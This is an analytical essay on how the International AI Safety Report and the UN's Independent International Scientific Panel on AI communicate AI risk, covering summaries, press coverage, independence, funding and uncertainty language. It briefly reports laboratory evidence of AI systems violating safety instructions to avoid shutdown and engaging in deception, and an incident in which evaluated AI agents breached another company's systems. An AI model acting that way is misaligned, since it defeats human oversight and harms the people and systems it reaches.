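# How international bodies communicate AI risk to policymakers and the public

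## The bodies, their reports and the route to readers

International bodies communicate AI risk mainly through assessment reports, in which experts review existing research for decision-makers and report no new experiments. Two sets of these reports matter most. Full editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government backs, came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), made up of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Panel.

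Both groups start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits may act too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) offer the second *International AI Safety Report* to help with this problem, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes in much the same terms. Neither group tells governments how to resolve it. The UN Panel's rule is that its work should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that it supplies evidence for decisions but does not recommend any. The *International AI Safety Report* series takes the same approach.

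### The International AI Safety Report

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the attending countries agreed to support an international, independent report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier" AI, roughly the most advanced systems of the day. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the chair's statement in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). An interim version came out on 17 May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page lists its main points, including several on which experts disagreed, such as whether slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress was possible.

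The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before a third summit, in Paris. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The report covers only general-purpose AI, the kind that can perform many different tasks. It describes what this AI can do, what risks come with it and what techniques exist for reducing them.

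The writers stopped work on the text on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, that were well above anything the writers had covered. Bengio added a note at the front saying that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) said they were starting a series of shorter Key Updates because a yearly report was too slow. The first, in October 2025, dealt with new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, which the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates to 25 November, dealt with technical safeguards and risk management.

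The authors, now guided by over 100 experts, narrowed the February 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues say they made the cut partly to complement the new UN Panel. Readers comparing the two editions could mistake this division of labour for a judgement that the omitted risks have gone away.

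The UK formally owns the series. Each edition carries the notice "Crown owned", and the 2025 edition has a number in the research series of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat together with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, the UK will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a suitable long-term international home for the report. But the writers have full discretion over the content, and the advisory panel gives only technical feedback. The report is "international" because of the people who write and review it. It is not a UN document, although the UN nominates a reviewer.

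### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 October 2023, days before Bletchley, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. UN records list 39 members from 33 countries. The group worked for about a year, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Member states took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

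Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gave the panel its legal basis on 26 August 2025. It provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They must give the Assembly one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, and may add thematic briefs when they see a need.

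The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which receives the annual report. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts at most two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and has no power to regulate. The co-chairs summarize each Dialogue, and those of the 2027 session must also seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. Governments therefore formally receive a finding from the Panel as one item on a crowded agenda, which is one reason the less formal routes matter.

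More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the UN Panel's *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the members by a vote in February 2026, and in March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Their Preliminary Report was due at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and Ressa told reporters that they wrote it in about a month and a half. A first comprehensive report is due in 2027. In the meantime the Panel has used its power to issue thematic briefs. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

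The UN holds the copyright to the Preliminary Report, but the Panel alone is responsible for its content, which does not represent the UN's views. UN staff, including some from its telecommunications and education agencies, support the Panel's work but do not review or approve its findings. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press dispute that the report establishes the Panel's independence.

Several older organisations also speak publicly about AI risk. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, publishes research on how AI may develop, including scenarios that Bengio and colleagues used in 2026. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, addresses AI mainly through ethical standards, above all its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) approaches the subject through economics, and a member of its research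 department advised on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, studies how AI affects jobs, and the Panel drew on its research.

These bodies do not all raise concerns at the same pace. At the July press conference, a Reuters reporter was surprised at how little concern the IMF and the World Bank had expressed about unequal access to AI. Bengio replied that such institutions are "very conservative" and wait for strong data, a habit that has earned them a good reputation but may not suit a technology that is changing so quickly.

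### From finding to reader

A finding usually passes through a full report, an executive summary, a press release, a press conference and a news story before it reaches the public. At each stage someone shortens it for a different audience. The Preliminary Report and its launch in July 2026 let readers follow a few findings through these stages.

The full report is for officials with technical staff, for researchers and for other advisory bodies. It leaves out whatever its authors could not agree on. In an automatic transcript that the United Nations published, Ressa called the Preliminary Report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree tend to move toward the centre. That is a fair description of consensus writing, although a member who thought the shared text too gloomy would also have had to compromise.

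The executive summary serves ministers, their advisers and most journalists. The summary of the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* is three pages long, while the report runs to 46 pages before its references. The report's web page offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, so people who read only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish cannot check the summary against the full text. The link between a claim and its source is the first thing lost in a summary. For example, the *Preliminary Report* summary cites "one study", without naming it, for the finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

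Press releases are for journalists, who need a news point and some quotations. The UN Panel's press release of July 2026 contains no figures from the findings and relies mostly on quotations from Guterres, another senior UN official and the two co-chairs. Conditions attached to a finding are easily lost in such a text. The executive summary reports evidence that, "in laboratory settings", AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio's quotation in the release refers only to "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". His phrase may well cover other evidence too, but a journalist who has only the release cannot tell, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) printed the sentence unchanged.

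Readers can also lose the distinction between evidence and advice. Guterres is free to urge governments to act, and does so in the release, but the Panel is not allowed to. UN News (2026), the UN's own news service, reported his message to governments, "do not wait", in its story about the Panel's report. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for one of the Panel's findings.

A release can also change after publication. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, went out on 3 February. An amended version followed two days later, after any reporter with a same-day deadline had filed.

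The audience at a press conference is the reporters in the room and whoever watches online, and the detail usually lost is what a number refers to. The Panel's summary puts the US share of computing power *among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers* at 75%, and China's at 15%. Ressa, opening the July briefing, gave the 75% as a share of "the world's largest AI clusters", which is close. The first reporter to ask a question, from the Italian agency ANSA, then put the two countries' combined share at about 90% of *global AI computing power*, a much wider claim. Neither co-chair corrected it, though Ressa gave the right basis later in the session. The doubling figure also lost its basis. Bengio said in his opening remarks that "technical progress" had been doubling every few months "according to some metrics", without mentioning the software tasks.

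News stories are for the general public, but officials read them too and may see a finding there before they see the summary. Dates are especially easy to lose in this coverage. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. By July the UN Panel's figure for weekly users of conversational AI was over a billion. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, a September story in Kenya's The Standard, still gave the 700 million figure in the present tense, after an event at Daystar University that the newspaper described as the report's release. The journalist had copied the number correctly, but it was seven months old, which is a long time in this field.

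A news story can now reach readers with a further summary attached. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* carries an agency report from September 2026 beneath three bullet points labelled "AI generated". In the story, the first expert to caution against "investing in fear" is Joelle Barral, a Panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, an AI developer. The bullet points omit her name and employer, which a reader might want to know before weighing the advice.

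Authors can skip some of these stages. On the day of the first Key Update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained it directly to readers in an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. This approach gives authors control of the wording, but it reaches only people who already follow the publication.

### Urgency, alarm and hype

Arguments about how these bodies communicate often depend on three words that people use loosely. The example sentences below are invented, and they all use the finding about software tasks to make the differences between the words easier to see.

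Urgency is the claim that a decision is needed soon, with the reason delay would do harm. For example, if the length of software task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will double at least three times before a retraining scheme that takes two years to set up can open, so waiting for clear job losses means starting late. A reader can test this claim, which weakens if the trend does not hold or the scheme takes less time to set up.

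Alarm is fear raised in an audience, so only a study of readers can establish that a text caused it. The sentence "Every few months the machines double in power, and your job is next in line" is written to frighten, but it may not alarm its readers, and a soberly worded sentence might. Alarm is not always a mistake, because the fear may match the evidence.

Hype is a description of what AI can do, good or bad, that goes beyond the evidence. An example is the claim that "AI can now do everything a software company does, without help and without errors." The finding behind it covered only certain tasks, and a system that can complete a task may still fail at it some of the time. The claim sounds positive, but it could alarm programmers as well as please investors.

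In practice the three overlap. On 21 September 2026, the day several Panel members told reporters in New York that apocalyptic talk does not help, the Panel's press release on the Hugging Face incident included the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The release also says that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control and does not treat the uncertainty as reassurance. Whether the quoted sentence conveys urgency or merely raises alarm depends a good deal on whether readers also see that caveat.

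## Establishing independence and the right to be believed

Few readers of an assessment report can check its findings, since that takes technical training and often access to systems that companies keep private. Readers therefore judge the report partly by who wrote it, how the authors worked and who could have pressured them. Much of the thinking about how such reports earn trust comes from environmental policy. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) argued that scientific advice is most likely to influence decisions when its audience finds it credible, salient and legitimate.

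Advice is credible when its evidence and reasoning are scientifically adequate. It is salient, or relevant, when it bears on a decision the reader has to make and arrives in time. It is legitimate when the people who produced it worked fairly and took account of people whose values and interests differ from their own. A report can have one of these qualities and lack another. A rigorous study of chip supply chains will not help an education minister who must decide whether to allow chatbots in schools. Policymakers may still discount a study of chatbots if the researchers ignored their country's schools and languages.

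Improving one quality often weakens another. Outside review makes a report more credible but takes months, during which AI changes and the report loses relevance. Engineers at AI companies know things about the newest systems that hardly anyone else does, but their presence on a panel makes outsiders suspect bias. Deciding how much to involve governments is harder still. Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while a panel cut off from governments may produce findings they have no use for.

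### Who controls the text

People most often compare AI panels with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments a large role. Governments help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. A plenary of all member states also sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest.

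Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. The procedure's one real advantage is that governments will find it awkward to dismiss sentences they have approved. But it is slow. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. An AI assessment published in 2026 on that timetable would have begun before the release of ChatGPT.

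Governments do not control the text of the *International AI Safety Report*. Their nominees comment on it, but the writers decide what it says. This arrangement dates from the 2024 interim edition, in which the UK government credited 75 experts with collective discretion over the content. According to Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, the chair, Bengio, had authority over the report's scope and over the choice of writers and senior advisers. The writers therefore decide the content independently of governments, but they owe their positions to a chair appointed by a single government.

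Governments had a say in who sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but have none in what its members write. The Secretary-General drew up the list of 40 members with "due consideration" to countries' nominations, and the General Assembly appointed them. Each member promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The panel's *Preliminary Report* states that the members had full discretion over its content and that it represents their "broad consensus", although no member has to endorse every point.

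This design came out of a hard negotiation. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and more influence over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the Panel would set its procedures. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work those out. This makes the Panel very independent of governments, but readers have no procedures to judge it against until it publishes them.

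Tucker and colleagues at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden centre their criticism on this gap. They want the Panel to publish how it assesses evidence, selects priorities and reaches decisions when members disagree. They also object that the report plays down disagreement and relies on developers' own data. They find it unclear whether states filter the Panel's output, but the public record is clearer than they suggest, since the members had full discretion and the UN does not approve their findings.

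The critics make a stronger case about the Panel's priorities. They ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk are so prominent when the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause are covered in less depth. They observe that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity. The executive summary does begin its account of risks with present harms, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, before turning to catastrophe, so the dispute is about depth and emphasis. But without an account of how the Panel ranked its topics, nobody outside it can tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgement or just the Panel's membership.

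Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own offices at a distance, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. Oweke says member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, and its staff handle the Panel's fundraising and communications. The *Preliminary Report* describes one safeguard, under which the three people who helped with editing and drafting answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. The note on this safeguard does not cover the nine rapporteurs, who came from five other parts of the UN system. Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the scientists and the secretariat because the coordinating office has its own policy mandate.

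### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025. Six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing its members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and European allies of the US voted in favour. Seventy-two of the UN's 193 members recorded no position.

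The US objected to the UN having this role at all. In *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, Desmarais quotes US representative Lauren Lovelace, who called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". Lovelace wanted the UN to focus on core missions such as peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, instead of "attempting to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

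This is wrong as a description of the Panel, which cannot regulate anything. It makes more sense as a worry about where the process might lead, since the same resolution set up the Global Dialogue. Lovelace did not challenge any member's competence in the remarks that Desmarais quotes, and two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the US disputed the Panel's legitimacy but not its scientific credibility.

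Ukraine supported the initiative but made a narrower complaint, about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists one member from Russia, Andrei Neznamov. He chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission and is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that also develops AI. Some supporters made their backing conditional. Digital Watch reports that the UK called trust in the Panel's independence, rigour, integrity and range of perspectives "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy.

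The vote limits what the Panel's communications staff can truthfully claim. They can say the Panel was "appointed by the General Assembly", but not that it is "backed by the world's governments", because the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not back it.

### Employers, donors and declarations

When António Guterres presented the 40 names in February 2026, he said they would serve in a personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript. Yet four of them work mainly for US technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft AI lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Members serving in a personal capacity speak for themselves and take no instructions, but their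 employers still pay their salaries.

The selection rules allowed this because a cap of two members per affiliation does not exclude people who work for AI companies. The panel also has commercial connections beyond the four US employers. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a research laboratory. Some members also have ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo, for instance, chairs the Japanese Cabinet Office's expert committee on AI strategy.

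Such people are worth including because a panel of only outsiders would know less about how companies build and test their systems. Four members out of 40 cannot write a report on their own, but the group works by broad consensus, so a few determined objectors may be able to weaken the wording. Oweke doubts that the Panel can avoid industry influence, and points out that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

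The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested getting the expertise another way, through separate advisory councils for industry and civil society and a limit of three experts with industry ties in any working group. A limit for each group is sensible because a few people have far more influence over a chapter than over a panel of 40.

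The Panel's funding raises similar questions. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General was to support the Panel "within existing resources". At the February press conference, a South African reporter asked how an organisation that was running out of money could do that, and Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funding. The *Preliminary Report* lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group.

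Tucker and colleagues reply that naming donors is only a start. The Panel has not published the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and in-kind support. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. But they find it awkward that the Panel warns about AI power concentrating in a few rich countries and companies while relying on three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They would prefer pooled contributions, so that no single donor's money pays for a particular output.

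Omidyar's money has also attracted attention because Omidyar Network disclosed an investment in Anthropic in April 2024, according to *Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest Allegations*, an article from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. The *Preliminary Report* has a box on Mythos, an Anthropic model, but its list of donors does not mention the investment. A reader would want to know about it, although it does not show that a donor influenced the text.

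On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times alleged more broadly that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed (Ahmed, 2026). The headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, attributes the word "conflicts" to the UN. That word could mean anything from an interest that a member declared and managed properly to one that nobody disclosed, and it does not by itself show that money changed a finding.

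The critics also have connections. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the July article, has received grants from Omidyar Network. Both facts appear beneath the article, and its authors want roughly the same disclosure for the Panel's members.

Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's FAQ, but their declarations are not published. Kahl adds that the declarations were assessed before the Secretary-General nominated anyone, and that measures were agreed where necessary, including recusal from particular discussions or decisions.

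Tucker and colleagues find that other international bodies vary in how much they publish about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, puts individual experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. The UN Panel's practice looks closest to the IPCC's, but Tucker and colleagues say it still needs a standing committee with recusal rules. They also recommend that the Panel publish itemized declarations, as the EMA does.

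It seems right for the UN Panel to publish its members' interests, despite its differences from the EMA. EMA experts help decide whether a company may sell a drug, while the UN Panel approves nothing, so a biased panel member could do less direct commercial harm. Publishing shareholdings and consultancies might also put off some good candidates. But several panel members work for companies whose products the Panel discusses. The public already knows who employs them, so the additional information would mostly concern investments, grants and recusals.

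The *Preliminary Report*, for example, cites an article about the diagnostic accuracy of a health assistant that runs on GigaChat, an AI model from the Sberbank group, where Neznamov works. The citation may be entirely proper, and Neznamov may have had nothing to do with that part of the report. A published record of recusals would show whether he had stepped aside, so readers would not have to take the Panel's word for it.

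The *International AI Safety Report* faces the same kind of question, mainly about the other roles of its chair, Bengio. Kahl reports that in April 2025 the UK government announced a £720,000 contract for Bengio's institute, Mila, without a competitive tender. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with the report's chair. There was a practical case for the contract, because the report needed researchers who answered to Bengio and Mila could employ them. The government carried out the legally required conflict-of-interest assessment. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

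Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The government says the board has no role in choosing grants. When asked, it did not say which interests board members had declared or who had recused themselves. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, but objects that each institution checks its own decision and nobody appears to review the roles together.

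Kahl praises the UN Panel for assessing interests before nomination, while Tucker and colleagues treat its lack of published declarations as a serious failing. The two positions are compatible, because Kahl is crediting the check itself and Tucker and colleagues want the public to see the result.

Speed also affects whether people believe the Panel. Members wrote the *Preliminary Report* in a month and a half, as part of a three-month process that included one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Panel calls the result a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation had not yet happened when the report went to governments. Postponing it was defensible because the report had to be ready for the Geneva meeting and was clearly labelled "preliminary". Neither reason will apply to the full report, due before the next Dialogue in May 2027. The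 thematic briefs also call for caution, since Oweke says they go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### The rule against recommendations

The Panel also tries to protect its independence by making no recommendations. Reporters pressed the co-chairs on this at the July launch, according to the United Nations transcript. The US government had just lifted an 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models, and an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio said that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and spoil its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

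A tougher objection came from a reporter for the French agency AFP, who said that the IPCC had also concentrated on describing and explaining the science thirty years ago, and "it didn't work". Many of its experts later joined the fight against climate change and told governments what to do. She asked whether the Panel should at least be able to say that a certain course could end in disaster.

Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". Whether an AI system can deceive its evaluators is a question of fact, while how much risk to accept in exchange for better medicine depends on what people want. If one group of experts answers both questions, anyone who dislikes their advice has a reason to attack their evidence, and the experts may be tempted to slant the evidence to support their advice.

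This is a good argument, but Bengio's example, the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary, does not quite fit it. The IPCC does not recommend policies either, and the wrangling happens because governments approve the wording. That is a reason to keep governments out of the drafting, as the Panel has done, but it is little evidence about whether scientists should give advice.

The AFP reporter's history is also inconclusive. Governments were slow to act on climate change after the IPCC described it, but they might have been just as slow if it had made recommendations. Oweke sees the record more favourably, as evidence that climate and biodiversity panels can prompt collective action when they balance science and politics well. Settling the question would require comparing these panels with a similar one that did give advice, which neither of them does.

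Bengio also answered that scientists can recommend policies elsewhere, as he and Ressa both do. This partly answers the objection, as long as audiences can tell which role a person is speaking in. At the launch, Ressa made her role clear once, saying "This is me speaking not as a panel chair" before telling reporters to take the issue to the public if governments failed to act. But later she made what most listeners would take as a recommendation while presenting what she called the report's "strongest directional claim". She said that governance should move from moderating content to the design of the systems, and that "you regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself".

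Some readers have also found recommendations in the report. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* describes a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund as the Panel's "proposed response" to countries' dependence on foreign technology. If the Panel means only to list options, it needs to set out several, with the evidence for and against each.

The Manushya Foundation, an Asian human rights organisation, makes the opposite criticism. In its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel*, it complains that the text "reeks of neutrality" and asks how a report with 386 references could be "so toothless". It argues that the evidence points to ownership, because a few companies and their shareholders hold the computing power and collect the wealth. The report instead describes a "divide" between countries,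 and it calls the question of who captures the surplus unresolved without pursuing it further. The Foundation wants the Panel to make ownership and the business model of large technology companies its central finding.

Bengio's distinction separates the two parts of the Foundation's demand. The first part raises questions of fact: who owns the data centres, who receives the income and whether a company earns more when lonely people talk to its chatbot for longer. The Panel could pursue these questions further without breaking its rule, so "neutrality" would be a poor reason not to. The executive summary already warns about capabilities concentrated in "a small number of firms and countries" and about wealth moving from labour to capital. But the Foundation also says that the owners do not deserve their wealth and that someone should remove the profit incentive. Those are preferences, and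 a panel that adopted them would lose the support of many of the governments it writes for.

The rule has a weakness that Bengio's answer does not address. Experts make value judgements before they write any advice, when they decide what to study and how to describe it. The Panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, drew this criticism. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the Panel chose that case and presented it mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions. They see it as a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and company conduct. They argue that the Panel's framing leads readers toward technical fixes and away from holding companies liable.

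The brief does discuss civil liability, which it calls an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs. It lists difficulties with applying liability to advanced AI, such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. It also says that words like "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand and that the behaviour follows from companies' choices. So the disagreement is largely about emphasis, and the critics' view that liability is already sufficient grounds for action is itself a policy position. Still, a minister who reads about a misaligned model rather than a negligent company will probably call a computer scientist rather than a lawyer. Because the Panel can influence that choice without recommending anything, it has a strong reason to explain how it selects and frames its cases.

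## Stating what is known and how sure the authors are

After a panel has chosen its cases, it still has to tell readers how sure it is of each finding. This is hard with AI because the evidence is often limited and experts interpret it differently. Both groups of authors acknowledge this in similar descriptions of the evidence dilemma, but they differ over what could go wrong if a government acts early.

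### Two wordings of the evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that a government that acts too early may entrench "ineffective interventions", while one that waits for proof may expose people to serious harm. They add in the introduction that early measures might even be harmful.

The summary by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives only the second downside. Policymakers need evidence to make "informed" decisions, but the moment to decide may have passed before they get it. The word "informed" hints that a decision without evidence could be a bad one, but a busy reader may not notice. In its later chapter on governance, the Panel describes a choice between deciding now "with insufficient scientific grounding" and waiting too long. That is closer to the February wording, but it still leaves out the possible consequences of a poorly grounded decision.

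Suppose a labour minister is considering a large retraining scheme because AI may displace office workers. The February wording would lead the minister to consider both the risk that job losses come before the scheme is ready and the risk that the scheme does not work. Bengio and colleagues report that studies of retraining have had mixed results, so the second risk is a real possibility. The minister might therefore start with a pilot, collect better employment data and set a date to review both. The July summary would lead the minister to consider only the first risk, and so naturally to conclude that the whole scheme should launch now.

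The Panel could defend a one-sided wording if it believed that delay causes most of the irreversible damage. It does write that mistakes in governing AI "are not always reversible", but that applies to hasty laws as well as late ones. In their July article, Tucker and colleagues give a recent example of haste, the 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models, which US officials imposed and lifted without any statutory process. They worry that the Panel will push governments toward more "reckless, discretionary interventions" by describing existing rules as unfit for the most advanced models. "Reckless" is their judgement, and the officials may have had good reasons for the suspension. But it shows that acting early has drawbacks, which the Panel could mention in half a sentence of its summary.

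In the United Nations transcript of the July launch, Ressa did give both sides, saying that policy fails when it waits for evidence and also "when it acts without it". Bengio added that governments should choose measures that hold up under several possible futures, and should take early signs of job losses seriously without relying on them entirely. This advice is more useful to a minister than either written version, and it does not recommend any particular policy.

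### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC uses calibrated language, a fixed set of terms with stated meanings, to tell readers how strong each finding is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two separate measures. Likelihood describes how probable an outcome is, and confidence describes how well founded the report's authors think a finding is.

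| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome that is "very likely" is also "likely". Other organisations have removed the overlap. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets out several such scales side by side. In the version that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses, "likely" stops at 90%, "very likely" covers 90–95% and "extremely likely" covers 95–99%.

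Confidence depends on the evidence and on how far experts agree about what it shows. Authors judge the evidence by its type, amount, quality and consistency. The IPCC arranges evidence and agreement in a grid, in which confidence rises as the evidence gets stronger and agreement increases.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Middling | Higher | Highest |
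| **Medium agreement** | Lower | Middling | Higher |
| **Low agreement** | Lowest | Lower | Middling |

Authors then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The grid is only a guide to that choice, and authors can also report just the evidence and the agreement.

An estimate of likelihood can be held with high or low confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can be very confident that the chance of heads is about 50%, while someone who has never seen the coin might give the same figure with hardly any confidence. A government should treat these two estimates differently, because in the second case it would be worth paying to test the coin.

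AI findings would be spread across the grid. The use of AI to make sexual abuse images of children would go at the top right, because investigators have documented thousands of examples and nobody seriously disputes that it happens. The effect of AI on total employment might go near the middle of the bottom row, because there are now a fair number of studies but economists draw different conclusions from them. The possibility that AI systems will one day escape human control belongs near the bottom left. These placements are rough, but a minister could still see from them that the three warnings differ greatly in how much evidence supports them and how far experts agree.

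A sound assessment can receive a low rating because the knowledge behind it is limited. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about "strength of knowledge", a similar idea from risk science that helps decision-makers judge whether to gather more data or go ahead with a plan. The paper also recommends ranges where a single figure would look too precise. For example, an evaluator might put the chance that a model gives inaccurate information at 25% to 50% instead of 40%.

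The IPCC scale would need some changes before an AI panel could use it. Its lowest band covers everything below 1%, so a one-in-200 chance of disaster gets the same label as a one-in-a-million chance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes finer bands, each covering probabilities ten times smaller than the last, and illustrates them with everyday comparisons. One of these comparisons is wrong, which shows how hard small probabilities are to grasp. The paper's table puts rolling three double sixes in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the odds are about 1 in 47,000.

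IPCC authors also tend to leave out findings in which they have very low confidence, according to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which describes a collection of IPCC statements. An AI panel that did the same would say little about the newest systems, for which there is the least evidence and governments most want help.

### How readers understand the words

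Fixed definitions help only if readers know them. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois $10 each to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they moved a slider to the probability they thought the IPCC authors meant, then gave the lowest and highest values that would fit.

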